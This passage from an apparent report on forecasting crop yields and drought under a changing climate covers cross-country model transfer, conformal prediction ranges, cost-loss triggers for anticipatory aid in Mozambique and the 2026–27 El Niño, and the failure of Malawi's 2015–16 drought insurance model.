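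Davenport, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Testing spatial out-of-sample area of influence for grain forecasting models*, used maize yields from Burkina Faso, Kenya, Malawi and Somalia to train random forests on either one country or three. They tested each model in countries outside its training data. The models trained on three countries were more accurate.

Pooling helps partly because it widens the range of yields a forest can forecast. The highest yield in the Somali data is 1.65 tonnes per hectare, barely above Kenya's average of 1.61, so a forest trained only on Somalia could not forecast yields as high as Kenya's better harvests. The pooled models also had two to five times as many records, and the study doesn't separate the benefit of more data from that of more varied data.

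Transfer worked best in districts with medium to high rainfall and worst where less than 500 mm falls in a year. Some of this difference arises because the average error is measured as a percentage of the yield. An error of 0.2 tonnes is 39 percent of Somalia's average yield but 12 percent of Kenya's. Even so, the transferred models are least reliable in dry, low-yielding places, where a famine warning service needs them most.

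Borrowing data from another country addresses covariate shift, but it can bring in concept shift, because farmers there sow different seed in different soil. Unchanging facts about a place can help a model account for these differences. In the forest models, soil quality and the share of land under crops were the most important inputs. In *Contrasting performance of panel and time-series data models for subnational crop forecasting*, Lee, Davenport and colleagues (2024) studied such inputs in Burkina Faso and Somalia. Button reports that combining soil type and livelihood zone with weather data made the forecasts more accurate.

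### Putting an honest range around a forecast

Conformal prediction leaves the model as it is and uses its past errors to build a range around each forecast. The procedure works with any model:

1. Train the model on some seasons and set aside n others for calibration.
2. Forecast each calibration season and record the absolute error.
3. Choose α, the acceptable share of misses, and sort the errors. Take the one at rank k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
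4. Add that error to the new forecast and subtract it to get the range.

Suppose nine calibration seasons gave errors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.1 tonnes. For an 80 percent range, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth-smallest error is 0.8, so the range extends 0.8 tonnes either side of the forecast. A forecast of 6 tonnes has a range of 5.2 to 6.8. For a 95 percent range, k is 10 × 0.95 = 9.5, rounded up to 10. There are only nine errors, so the range has no limits. A finite 95 percent range needs at least 19 calibration seasons.

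The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning every ordering of the seasons is equally likely. The new season's error is then equally likely to take any of the ten ranks, so it has at least an 80 percent chance of being among the eight smallest. The argument requires no assumption about the crop or the model.

The argument fails in a changing climate because the hottest seasons now tend to come last. In the invented district, the regression tree's errors in training seasons never exceed 0.25 tonnes, so a conformal range for the season with 120 degree-days would run from about 7 to 7.5 tonnes, but the true yield is 4 tonnes.

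Because neighbouring counties share each season's weather, the calibration set should also consist of whole seasons, not of many counties from a few seasons.

Even where the guarantee holds, it applies only on average. If one year in five is a drought, an 80 percent range can meet its guarantee while missing the actual outcome in every drought year.

Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, measured how badly such ranges can fail. They tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, including concrete strength and power plant output on days hotter than any in the training data. The ranges were meant to contain the true value 95 percent of the time. When the test data resembled the training data, the conformal methods' ranges contained it at least 94.6 percent of the time on every dataset.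 When the test data lay beyond the training range or came from a new regime, the ranges from the 11 methods that always gave a finite range contained it only 40 to 75 percent of the time on average. Harvest data are noisier than these engineering data, but the ranges fail for the same reason, which is that conditions differ from those in the training data.

### What adaptive ranges repair

Weighted conformal prediction adjusts for covariate shift by giving each calibration season a weight w(x), the ratio of how common its weather is now to how common it was in the calibration data. The forecast range then extends to the smallest error at which seasons with errors that size or smaller hold at least 80 percent of the total weight. That total includes the new season's weight, and its unknown error is treated as infinite. According to *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for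 Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025), this restores the coverage guarantee if the weights are known and only the inputs have shifted.

In the example, suppose the seasons with errors of 0.8 and 1.1 tonnes were the only hot ones, and the new season is hot too. If hot seasons have become three times as common relative to the others, the total weight is 7 + 2 × 3 + 3 = 16.

| Errors up to | Share with equal weights | Share with hot seasons weighted 3 |
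|---|---|---|
| 0.7 t | 70% | 44% |
| 0.8 t | 80% | 63% |
| 1.1 t | 90% | 81% |

The range widens from ±0.8 to ±1.1 tonnes. If hot seasons have become five times as common, the share at 1.1 tonnes is only 17 out of 22, or 77 percent, which is too low to set a limit, so the range has none. Two hot seasons are too few to draw conclusions about a climate in which such seasons are normal.

Gradual drift needs a different method, because the forecaster may not know what is changing. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes a version of conformal prediction that gives more weight to recent errors. It can respond to concept shift, since recent errors reflect today's seed and farming, but the weighting shrinks the effective record. If each season counts 10 percent less than the one after it, past seasons hold at most 90 percent of the total weight and the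 new season holds the rest, so the method cannot give a finite 95 percent range, however long the record.

Other versions widen the range after each miss and narrow it after each success. Over time, the share of misses reaches its target on any data. But with an 80 percent range and a typical adjustment rate of 0.05, the mathematical guarantee puts that share within 5 percentage points of the target only after 340 harvests, or 340 years for a crop harvested once a year. A river-flow forecast with daily feedback would reach the same point within a year.

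*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build prediction ranges that stay valid for any shift up to a size the forecaster chooses. Nobody knows the right size for heat that a region has never experienced.

### Declining to forecast

A forecaster can also decline to give a number when the season is too different from the training data. Weighted conformal prediction does this automatically by returning an unlimited range. In the engineering tests, it gave no usable range for 85 percent of the points under the most severe shift. Lawal and colleagues found that this happened as often with exact weights as with estimated ones, so the cause was a shortage of relevant calibration data. Crop models, with only 20 or 30 seasons of data, would run short much sooner.

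Ranges that are too wide can be just as uninformative. In the same tests, Gaussian processes, a statistical method whose ranges widen farther from the data, sometimes captured every true value only because their ranges were twice as wide as the whole spread of outcomes. For a crop that yields between 0 and 10 tonnes, that would be a range 20 tonnes wide.

A model that refuses to forecast some cases can still be unreliable on the rest. On the concrete data, the weighted method answered for only a few points beyond the training range, and its 95 percent ranges contained the true value for only 67 percent of them. Refusals based on inputs also miss concept shift. Forecasters should publish the share of refusals alongside the accuracy of the forecasts they issue, because a system could otherwise look excellent by answering only in easy years.

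The dissimilarity index can also be used to decide when not to issue a forecast, but the evidence that this works for African maize is incomplete. Davenport and colleagues related the index to forecast errors, but their main chart leaves out districts with errors above 45 percent and shows only the pairs of countries where errors fell with rainfall, as they had expected.

Withholding a forecast also does harm, because it leaves people without one in the seasons when they most need it. An agency therefore needs a substitute ready, such as a field survey or a panel of analysts, and should state why the model gave no figure. Otherwise, readers may take the missing forecast to mean that nothing is wrong.

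### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it needs | Shift it can reduce or flag | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting bad years | Past bad years of the right kind | Covariate, some concept | Weak: one drought, almost no gain |
| Weather pretraining | Long weather records from many places | Covariate | Moderate: two crops, one region, a second team's test on 2012 |
| Driver selection | Decades of daily weather and yields | Covariate, by removing false drivers | Moderate in simulations, weak on real harvests |
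| Simulation hybrids | A simulation with the right response to heat | Covariate | Strong that simulations of rice need correcting, weak on forecasts |
| Borrowed harvests | Good records from similar countries | Covariate | Moderate: four countries, weakest in dry areas |
| Conformal ranges | 19 or more calibration seasons for a 95% range | Covariate if weighted, slow drift if recent errors count more | Strong without shift; poor results under severe shift, in engineering |
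| Declining to forecast | A measure of distance from the training data | Covariate | Moderate in engineering, weak for crops |

None of the methods deals well with an abrupt concept shift, such as a jump in fertiliser prices, unless the model already takes the changed condition as an input.

Forecasters can't rely on past seasons to choose among the methods either. Lawal and colleagues tuned every method on data like its training data, as a forecaster would have to. Gains on that data predicted gains under mild shift, but their correlation with gains under severe shift was only 0.04. Driver selection and borrowed harvests are sensible first steps because they use records that many agencies already hold. Weather pretraining has the largest measured gain, so it is the method most worth testing outside the United States.

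## Setting a trigger when the forecast probability may be wrong

Drought forecasts give an aid agency a probability, often months ahead, and the agency has to decide whether it is high enough to justify spending money. In anticipatory action, which delivers aid on a forecast before the harm occurs, the partners make that decision in advance. They write a plan for who will get cash, seed or water, agree on a threshold called a trigger, and set the money aside. When a forecast crosses the trigger, they can spend the money without a new round of fundraising. Drought insurance like Malawi's also pays out at a threshold, but on losses estimated after the rain has failed.

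### When acting is worth the cost

Suppose that helping a district before a drought costs C, and that a drought without this help causes a loss L. Assume for now that the help averts the whole loss. If p is the probability of drought, acting costs C for certain and waiting costs p × L on average. Acting is cheaper when p × L > C, so the agency should act when:

p > C / L

If C is $2 million and L is $10 million, the trigger is 20 percent. A wrong probability does harm only if it and the true probability fall on opposite sides of the trigger.

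| Forecast | True probability | Decision | Expected cost | Expected cost of the better decision | Waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | Act | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 35% | Wait | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 25% | Act | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

The forecast of 60 percent has the largest error, but the error causes no waste because the agency should also act at the true probability of 25 percent. A wrong decision wastes L times the distance between the true probability and the trigger. Acting unnecessarily can waste at most 2, when drought was impossible, whereas wrongly waiting can waste up to 8, when drought was certain.

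An agency that doubts its forecast should use the average of the probabilities it considers plausible. If the forecast is 18 percent but the agency thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 8 or 38 percent, the average is 23 percent and it should act.

Aid rarely prevents the whole loss. If it prevents a share a, the agency should act only when p > C / (aL). The table applies this threshold to the two errors above.

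| Share of loss averted | Trigger | Waste when forecast is 30%, truth 15% | Waste when forecast is 10%, truth 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 25% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 40% | 0 | 0 |

As aid becomes less effective, a false alarm becomes more expensive compared with a miss. If aid averts only half the loss, both errors in the table are harmless because the agency rightly waits in either case. But if the forecast probability were 50 percent and the true probability 15 percent, the agency would act and waste 1.25, compared with 0.5 if aid averted the whole loss.

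Some aid is useful even in a good season, and aid workers call such actions "no-regret". If seed and cash are worth 1 to a district whatever the weather, the net cost of acting falls from 2 to 1. The trigger then falls to 10 percent, again assuming that the aid averts the whole loss.

### Choosing a trigger from past forecasts

The rule assumes that a forecast of 20 percent means a 20 percent chance. Forecasters check this with hindcasts, which are forecasts made now for past years using only the data available at the time. *Ready, Set & Go! An anticipatory action system against droughts* (Guimarães Nobre, Towner and colleagues, 2024) describes how WFP and Mozambique's weather institute used hindcasts to set triggers. The system was running in 11 pilot districts in the 2023–24 season. It uses no machine learning. Its rainfall forecasts come from a physical simulation run by the European Centre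 for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, and a statistical correction adjusts some of them.

The team set each district's triggers in four steps:

1. Take the simulation's forecasts for 1993 to 2021. Each consists of 25 or 51 runs with slightly different starting conditions.
2. Count the share of runs with an SPI of −1 or below over two or three months of the rainy season. This share is the forecast probability of severe drought, which should occur about once every six or seven years.
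3. Try every pair of triggers from 0 to 100 percent, in steps of one point, for two forecasts issued a month apart. That makes 10,201 pairs for each set of dates.
4. Keep the pair that would have caught the most droughts with the fewest false alarms.

Mozambique's system releases aid only after two forecasts in a row cross their triggers. In Chibuto district, for example, the "Ready" phase starts when the August forecast gives a high probability of a dry October and November, and staff then prepare documents and purchases. If the September forecast also crosses its trigger, the district is "Set" and aid goes out. With a single alert, 59 percent of Mozambique's districts had a trigger that met the partners' quality criteria. Requiring two alerts raised this to 73 percent, and the statistical correction raised it to 76 percent. The warning time also grew from two months to almost three.

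Staff need at least a month to deliver aid, so they can't always use the most accurate forecast. In about two-thirds of northern districts, the most accurate forecast of drought between November and January is the one issued in November, which is too late.

Each district can have two kinds of trigger. "Emergency" triggers accept more false alarms and apply after a bad year, when families have less to fall back on. "General" triggers apply otherwise. The emergency trigger is lower under the cost-loss rule because a drought does more harm to people who have already sold their animals. If the loss doubles and the cost of acting stays the same, the trigger probability halves, for example from 20 to 10 percent.

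The hit rate, the share of past droughts that the triggers caught, averaged from 61 percent for general triggers late in the season to 77 percent for emergency triggers early in the season. The false alarm ratio, the share of alerts that no drought followed, averaged 10 to 16 percent across the same groups and reached 20 percent late in the season in the south. The researchers did not count an alert as false if the SPI then fell to −0.68 or below, which happens in about one year in four by chance. They reason that aid still helps in a season that narrowly misses the definition of severe drought.

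These scores are based on very few events. Over 29 years, a district should have between four and five severe droughts for any given period, so one more hit or miss changes its hit rate by more than 20 percentage points. The average false alarm ratio corresponds to about one false alarm per district, or none.

The researchers also chose the triggers using the same years on which they scored them. They left out one year at a time when fitting the statistical correction, but not when choosing the triggers. Chance alone can then produce good scores. A rule that issued alerts at random in four of the 29 years would catch at least three of five droughts about 1 percent of the time, and an analyst who tried 50 unrelated rules of this kind would have about a 40 percent chance of finding one that did. Most of the 10,201 pairs are related, because a trigger of 31 percent usually picks out the same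 years as one of 32 percent. The forecasts seem to have real skill, especially early in the season, but the hit rates will probably be lower in new seasons.

### What a shifting climate does to a trigger

The table shows how much a fall in accuracy would add to the expected cost per season, using C = 2 and L = 10 and assuming that aid averts the whole loss. The first trigger has roughly Mozambique's scores, and the degraded trigger's scores are invented.

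| Policy | Drought in 16% of seasons | Drought in 35% of seasons |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | 1.60 | 3.50 |
| Act every season | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Trigger with 70% hit rate, 15% false alarms | 0.74 | 1.63 |
| Degraded trigger with 40% hit rate, 50% false alarms | 1.22 | 2.66 |
| Perfect forecast | 0.32 | 0.70 |

Even the degraded trigger is better than never acting if droughts stay rare, but it is worse than helping the district every season if they become common. An agency in a drying region should therefore compare its trigger with helping every season as well as with doing nothing.

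At these costs, many false alarms are also acceptable. A looser trigger with a 90 percent hit rate and 50 percent false alarms would cost 0.74 per season when droughts are rare, the same as the stricter one. If aid averted only half of the loss, the stricter trigger would cost less.

A changing climate can make Mozambique's triggers less reliable. The SPI uses 1981 to 2018 as its reference period, so if the country becomes drier, severe droughts as defined by the SPI will become more frequent and the money will run out sooner. The simulation's errors may also change. Suppose a trigger of 30 percent worked in the hindcasts because the simulation tended to produce too few dry runs, so that drought followed about half of the 30 percent forecasts. If the simulation produces too many dry runs in a warmer ocean, drought might follow only 15 percent of them. The trigger would stay the same, and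 no one would notice the problem until after several false alarms.

The statistical correction also depends on the past. It sorts seasons into El Niño, La Niña (the opposite, cool phase) and neutral years. Within each group, it ranks a forecast SPI among past forecasts and replaces it with the observed SPI of the same rank. If the driest tenth of past El Niño forecasts were at or below −0.8 and the driest tenth of actual El Niño seasons were at or below −1.4, a forecast of −0.8 becomes −1.4. A forecast drier than any past one has no rank to match, so the correction must extrapolate. It also treats all El Niño years as one group, although the hindcast period contains only two very strong ones, 1997–98 and 2015–16. The team used the correction only where it had improved the hindcasts, which was in 24 percent of cases.

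El Niño is an imperfect guide to drought. Guimarães Nobre and colleagues counted severe dry periods across Mozambique's districts since 1981 and found an average of 66 in El Niño years, 41 in neutral years and 31 in La Niña years. In the south, only the 1991–92 and 2015–16 seasons ranked among the five worst both early and late in the rains. The 1997–98 season did not, despite a very strong El Niño.

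### The activations of 2023–24

In July 2023, forecasts of an El Niño drought led WFP and its partners to act in Lesotho, Madagascar, Mozambique and Zimbabwe. They used $14 million of pre-arranged funding to provide cash, drought-tolerant seed and safe water, and sent warnings to more than 1.2 million people. WFP's *Anticipating the impact of drought in southern African countries* (2024) calls this the largest use of anticipatory action in southern Africa up to that time.

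Severe drought followed in much of the region, including most of Zimbabwe. In Mozambique, the new system issued its first real alerts, for districts in Gaza, Sofala and Tete provinces, and the country suffered drought that season. The false alarm ratio for 2023–24 is unknown, because neither WFP's summary nor the UN's accounts of the season list any district where the forecast drought failed to arrive, and the study of Mozambique's system scores forecasts only up to 2021.

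The timing of the drought makes it hard to count hits and false alarms. The rains recovered in December and January and then failed in February, so a district with an alert for a dry December and January could have had a near-normal SPI for those months and still lost its maize. The system would count that alert as a false alarm, although the aid was needed. Guimarães Nobre and colleagues acknowledge that an SPI over several months can miss short, damaging dry spells. A hit rate that covers only places with a trigger would also leave out Malawi and Zambia, which had the same drought but were not among WFP's four countries.

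PreventionWeb's *Anticipatory action for drought in Southern Madagascar* reports that three districts crossed their trigger in July 2023, three months before the season began. The trigger is 55 percent on a score that combines rainfall forecasts with soil moisture, vegetation, food prices and household diets. Aid agencies chose this level by comparing past scores with past harvest losses and hunger. Including prices and diets offers some protection if the link between rain and hunger changes. But the score is not a probability, so an agency can't compare it with C / L until it knows how often serious harm has followed a score of 55 percent.

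| Outcome in southern Madagascar | Aided households compared with others |
|---|---|
| Food consumption score (variety and frequency of foods eaten) | about 3 points, or 12%, better |
| Coping index (how often families skip meals, borrow food and so on) | about 7 points, or 34%, lower |
| Planted crops | 78%, against 60% |
| Bought and used fertiliser | 38%, against 12% |

If the percentages are relative to the households without aid, the coping index fell from about 21 to 14. That is a substantial change because, in the IPC's reference table, 19 or more is a sign of Phase 3 (Crisis) or worse. The food consumption score rose only from about 25 to 28. Of those who received aid, 77 percent said it came in time to help.

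Comparing households that received early aid with households that received none shows that the aid helped, but not that acting on a forecast was better than helping later. To test that, evaluators would need a third group that received the same aid after the harvest failed. Cash and seed would also have helped in a normal year, so good results for households are weak evidence that the trigger was right.

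FAO's *El Niño 2023–2024* (2025) reports that the agency acted in 24 countries before and during the same El Niño and reached 1.7 million people. In Mozambique, households that received farm inputs, water-saving equipment and training before the drought resorted less often to damaging ways of coping, such as using up their assets. PreventionWeb's *Using El Niño Impact Analysis to Inform Policy* also puts the return at up to $3 in avoided losses and added benefits for each dollar spent.

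The trigger depends on this return, and estimates of it vary widely. If each dollar spent averts R dollars of loss when the hazard strikes, the cost-loss rule is to act when the forecast probability p exceeds 1/R. A return of $3 gives a trigger of 33 percent. FAO and WFP's 2026 appeal cites up to $7, which gives 14 percent, and Guimarães Nobre and colleagues cite $34 from Nepal, which gives 3 percent. The FAO figures are upper limits, so average returns would justify higher triggers.

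### The El Niño of 2026–27

In early December 2026, conditions are outside those in the triggers' hindcasts. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) describes the current El Niño as the strongest since modern records began in 1950 in *Record-breaking El Niño set to continue until at least March 2027* (2026), and expects it to peak in December or January. WMO's *El Niño/La Niña Update (November 2026)* (2026) puts the chance that El Niño conditions continue at close to 100 percent through March, 90 percent for February to April and 80 percent for March to May.

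In October, WMO's *Global Seasonal Climate Update for November-December-January 2026* (2026) forecast that the central Pacific would be about 3.8 °C warmer than normal from November to January. Earlier strong El Niño events reached about 3 °C. WMO's head, Celeste Saulo, said this took the event "out of our records, out of our statistics", according to allAfrica's *UN Agencies Appeal for Help to Protect Weakest From Unprecedented El Niño* (2026).

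NOAA, the US weather agency, is less certain of a record. Its Climate Prediction Center's *ENSO Diagnostic Discussion* (2026), issued on 12 November, gave about a 60 percent chance that the event would exceed every El Niño since 1950. The center's *ENSO* (2026) put the central Pacific at 2.4 °C above normal at the end of November, just under the 2.5 °C that the three-month average must reach to set a record.

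Much of the difference comes from how El Niño is measured. NOAA subtracts the average warming of the whole tropics, so its index shows how much warmer the central Pacific is than other tropical seas. Comparing the region only with its own past temperature also picks up the general warming of the oceans. A trigger based on that comparison would release money more and more often as the seas warmed, even if El Niño itself had not changed.

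The forecast probability has also changed quickly. In October, the NOAA Climate Prediction Center's *El Niño/Southern Oscillation (ENSO) Diagnostic Discussion* (2026) gave an 83 percent chance of a record El Niño for October to December, but a month later the figure was about 60 percent. A plan that released money at 75 percent would have done so in October, while one that required two consecutive forecasts at that level would not have. A very strong El Niño was still likely in both months, so this change would matter little for drought aid. NOAA adds that even a very strong event does not guarantee the usual effects on rainfall.

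Central America's dry corridor has already had its driest first crop season in four decades and lost more than 75 percent of the crop in many areas, according to FAO and WFP's joint news release on the November hunger hotspots. In southern Africa, the rainy season has only begun. Projections for the months to March 2027 already put as many as 3 million Zimbabweans, 2.6 million Malawians and 1.8 million Mozambicans in Phase 3 or worse, but these people depend mostly on food from the previous harvest. Hunger from a failed 2027 harvest would peak a year later. WFP estimates that the event could add 49 million or more to the number of acutely hungry people before 2028, according to allAfrica's *At COP31, World Food Programme Urges Use of Innovative Finance* (2026).

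### A plan with a fifth of its money

FAO and WFP plan to protect 9 million people in 22 countries before the worst effects of El Niño arrive. The plan began as a joint appeal in June 2026. FAO's *Bracing for El Niño* asked for $202 million to help 8.8 million people, or about $23 each. The agencies could already help 1.2 million of them and needed another $167 million for the rest.

The most recent funding figures come from Mark Roberts, who campaigns for more hunger aid and so has an interest in stressing the shortfall. In *The Forecast Worked. The Money Did Not* (2026), he reports that the appeal had received about $40 million by 25 September. The June figures imply that the agencies already had $35 million. If the $40 million includes that sum, donors had added only about $5 million in three months. At $23 a person, $40 million would protect about 1.7 million people, the number FAO reached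 in 2023–24.

| Money for the 2026–27 El Niño | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| FAO and WFP appeal, requested | $202 million | 18 June |
| FAO and WFP appeal, received | about $40 million | 25 September |
| UN emergency fund (CERF), ready to spend | up to $100 million | 13 July |
| CERF, released for 11 countries | more than $50 million | 21 October |
| All sources, as counted by Oxfam | about $450 million | 22 October |

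The CERF figure for July comes from allAfrica's *UN Relief Chief Calls for Early Action* (2026). For comparison, donors gave about $2 billion of the $5 billion that agencies requested for the 2015–16 El Niño. No country pledged El Niño aid at the UN climate summit in November, according to Roberts's *COP31 Outcome* (2026).

Unlike an appeal, a trigger has money set aside before the forecast. Honduras had both a trigger and an appeal in 2026. In March, a forecast released $4 million of CERF money to protect up to 65,000 people. The spring crop then failed almost completely across the dry corridor, and in September the UN and its partners appealed for $60 million to help 538,000 people. The trigger worked as designed, but its plan covered only about 12 percent as many people as the appeal.

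The cost-loss rule also assumes that an agency can pay to act every time the probability passes the trigger. Suppose that two districts have drought probabilities of 60 and 25 percent, with C = 2 and L = 10 in each. Both pass the 20 percent trigger, but each dollar spent averts $3 of expected loss in the first district and $1.25 in the second. An agency that can afford to help only one should choose the first. Triggers chosen for a fully funded plan are therefore too low for a plan with a fifth of the money, and the agency has to rank the districts that pass them.

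### Judging the triggers in 2027

By May 2027, rainfall records will show which districts in southern Africa had an SPI of −1 or below. Evaluators could then group the districts by whether they had an alert and whether drought followed. Mozambique's triggers would be performing as designed if they caught roughly 61 to 77 percent of droughts and no more than about 20 percent of alerts were false.

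Matching those figures would still be modest evidence, because one El Niño affects the whole region at once and its districts are not independent tests. If the south is dry everywhere, a system that issued alerts in every southern district would score very well without any skill at telling districts apart. Northern Mozambique is a harder test, because El Niño often brings extra rain to Cabo Delgado and Niassa between October and December. Alerts there for those months would suggest that the system was responding to Pacific conditions rather than the local forecast.

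Evaluators would learn most about whether the trigger was at the right level from the districts closest to it. With C / L at 20 percent, drought should follow in more than one in five of the districts just above the trigger and in fewer than one in five of those just below it. Most alerts just above a well-set trigger would therefore be false alarms. If drought struck half of the districts just below the trigger, either the trigger was too high or the forecasts were too low. Because the districts share their weather, evaluators would need to pool this count with counts from several other seasons before changing the trigger.

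Evaluators should also check harvest records. If a district's crop fails despite normal rainfall totals, a trigger based on those totals measured the wrong thing, even if the forecast was right. They should also check whether seed arrived before planting and cash before families sold their assets, since late aid averts less of the loss and so raises the forecast probability needed to justify acting.

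None of this will be possible unless agencies now publish the forecast probability, trigger and decision for every district, including districts where they chose to wait. Hunger figures will come later, when analysts assess the October 2027 to March 2028 lean season.

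## Decisions made on forecasts that proved wrong

In 2016 an insurer refused Malawi a drought payout because its model estimated that almost nobody was in need. Decisions based on wrong or misread forecasts also did harm in India in 2022, in Malawi in 2001–02 and in southern Africa in 1997–98. These forecasts came from a crop-water model, official harvest estimates and a seasonal rainfall outlook, not from modern machine-learning systems.

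### Malawi's drought policy, 2015–16

Malawi bought cover for the 2015–16 season from African Risk Capacity (ARC), the African Union agency that also insured it in 2023–24. ARC sells parametric insurance, which pays when a model's output crosses a trigger. It can pay quickly because no one has to assess losses on the ground, but it carries basis risk, the chance that the payout does not match the loss. A country may suffer a drought and receive nothing, or receive money after a fair season.

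ARC's model, Africa RiskView, turns rainfall into money in four steps:

1. It adds up satellite estimates of rainfall for each ten-day period of the season.
2. It compares them with the water needs of a reference crop, using the same water requirement index as FEWS NET.
3. Where the index falls below a benchmark, the median of the last five seasons, it uses fixed data on poverty and farming to estimate how many people the shortfall affects.
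4. It multiplies that number by a cost per person.

Reeves (2017), in *The wrong model for resilience*, a report for the charity ActionAid, gives the terms of the policy. Malawi paid a premium of $4.7 million. In return it would receive about 27 percent of the modelled cost above a threshold:

payout = 0.27 × (modelled cost − $58.58 million), up to $30 million

The threshold corresponded to 1.39 million people, or about $42 each. The table applies these terms to estimates made during and after the season.

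| Estimate | People affected | Cost at $42 each | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, mid-season | 2–4 million | $84–169 million | $7–30 million |
| Model, end of season | 20,594 | $0.9 million | none |
| Model, after correction | about 2.1 million | $89 million | $8.1 million |
| National assessment | 6.5 million | $274 million | $30 million |

The first row is a range because the UK aid-funded *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity (ARC)* (e-Pact, 2017) gives both 2 and 4 million. The rains started late, and long dry spells followed, with unusual heat. Heavy rain came late in the season, and the model's estimate dropped sharply. In April 2016 the government's coordinator and other members of Malawi's technical working group refused to sign the end-of-season report because it did not match the ruined crops they could see.

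That month the president declared an emergency. In May the Malawi Vulnerability Assessment Committee found that 6.5 million people would need food aid, over 300 times the model's figure. The two figures measure different things, because the model counts only people affected by that season's low rainfall, while the committee also counted those left short of food by earlier floods, the previous poor harvest or high prices. But the model also got the location wrong. It placed its 20,594 people in two central districts, while the committee's surveys found the worst hunger in the south.

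### Why the model found so few people

African Risk Capacity (2016) attributed the forecast error to the model's assumption that farmers grew maize varieties that take 120 to 140 days to mature, when they had switched to maize that takes about 90. Reeves reports that the faster-maturing maize made up about 60 percent of the crop.

In an invented example, maize needs 40 mm of water every ten days and gets it, except in two rainless periods. A 90-day crop receives 280 of the 360 mm it needs, or 78 percent. A 130-day crop receives 440 of 520 mm, or 85 percent, so the same dry spell looks milder. Malawi's late rain widened the gap because the model counted it as water for slow maize that would still have been growing, but it came too late for much of the maize in the fields.

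Part of the switch to fast maize was a response to a forecast. e-Pact found that the government expected El Niño, advised farmers to plant quick-maturing varieties and gave the seed to about 1.8 million people through its subsidy programme. A three-week dry spell then came while that maize was flowering. The switch caused concept shift, because the same rain now produced a different harvest. Checking the rainfall data would not have revealed this, and ARC found that its satellite estimates agreed with Malawi's rain gauges.

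It is disputed how much of the error the maize variety explains. According to VOA's *Drought Insurance 'An Experiment That Failed' in Malawi*, ARC said that slow-maturing maize survived the drought and fast-maturing maize did not. But the household survey that ARC commissioned found low yields in both. The model's reference crop was also already an average of three common varieties, which should have reduced the mismatch. e-Pact's evaluators judged the maize variety a significant cause of the error but could not confirm that it was the only one.

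Several other settings pushed the estimate down:

- The model used a fixed, typical rate of evaporation, so the heat had no effect on the crop's water needs. In the survey, 53 percent of farmers said that heat had made the dry spells worse.
- The five-season benchmark was low because most of those seasons had been dry. Rainfall therefore counted as below normal in only two districts.
- The model assumed that maize would establish itself after 20 mm of rain in ten days, even if a dry spell followed immediately.
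- It gave no extra weight to a water shortage at flowering, when maize is most vulnerable.

*Risk Model Sensitivity & Robustness Analysis* (Bavandi 2017), a World Bank study, supports ARC's emphasis on the maize. Bavandi changed the model's settings for Malawi one at a time, in about 40 ways, and recalculated every season from 1984 to 2016. Shortening the crop's growing period to 90 days had the largest effect, while using a longer benchmark or current evaporation data ranked in the lower half by size of effect. But these are typical effects over three decades, and 2015–16 was an unusual season. An ARC presentation that Reeves quotes called it a "perfect storm" in which all the inaccuracies pushed the same way.

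Changed farming is therefore the largest cause anyone has identified, and the model left it out because its information was out of date. El Niño explains the drought but not why the model failed to detect it. Climate change may have added to the heat, though neither ARC nor the evaluators measured how much. Politics may have played a part before the season began. Some members of the working group told e-Pact that they would not yet have recommended the model but had no chance to say so, while others said the group had reached a consensus.

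### From refusal to $8.1 million

ARC sent a team to three districts in April and May 2016. It then hired a researcher from Lilongwe University of Agriculture and Natural Resources, who studied five districts in May and surveyed the whole country in August and September. On 14 November ARC announced that it had corrected the reference crop and amended the policy, and that it would pay about $8.1 million. The money arrived in January 2017.

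The operations plan had assumed a payout in May and food distribution by August. Malawi received the money about eight months late, in the middle of the lean season. It planned to spend $2.4 million on cash transfers, $2.6 million on beans and other pulses, and the remaining $3.1 million on refilling the national grain reserve. The government and the UN had estimated that the whole response would cost $395 million, so the payout covered about 2 percent of it.

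ActionAid called the insurance a failed experiment. Reeves argued that the model was too opaque for Malawi's own experts to check, that ARC had no set procedure for reviewing a refusal, and that the premium would have done more good if spent on social protection, irrigation or a contingency fund. The report also cites a cost-benefit analysis by the economists Clarke and Hill, which ARC had requested. They found that if each dollar of payout costs $1.50 to deliver, insurance that pays more often than once in six years is worth less to a country than receiving the premiums directly. Malawi's policy was designed to pay about once in five years.

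African Risk Capacity replied that ActionAid had judged the scheme on one season in one country. It said that pooling countries' risks roughly halves the cost of cover, that governments with large deficits cannot set aside savings for droughts, and that early, planned aid is more than four times as cost-effective as the usual appeals. Senegal, Niger and Mauritania had paid $8 million in premiums and received $26.3 million after the 2014 drought. ARC added that the model had triggered the Malawi payment once the wrong data were corrected, so the payment was neither a favour nor the result of negotiation.

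Reeves and ARC both overstate their case. Reeves suggests that Malawi might pay about $24 million over five years and get back only $8.1 million, but that assumes a single, small payout. With a policy for the previous season, Malawi would have received $15.6 million. ARC's claimed fourfold benefit depends on early aid, and this aid was late.

ARC also said that the model had performed as designed once it had accurate data. The correction is weak evidence for that, because ARC chose the new settings after it knew how many people were hungry. According to Reeves, an earlier ARC analysis had found that changing the maize variety raised the estimate, but not by enough to trigger a payout. Even the corrected model's estimate was less than a third of the number in the national assessment. If it had matched that assessment, the policy would have paid the full $30 million.

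### What changed in Malawi's insurance

Malawi did not renew the policy for 2016–17. African Risk Capacity (ARC) reported in *Lessons Learned* (2017) that it now let governments use several reference crops in one country and more than one rule for when sowing starts. It also added a checklist to guide the choice of settings and a committee to review whether they reflect current farming. ARC listed the effects of temperature, mid-season dry spells, consecutive droughts and rising food prices among the weaknesses it still had to address.

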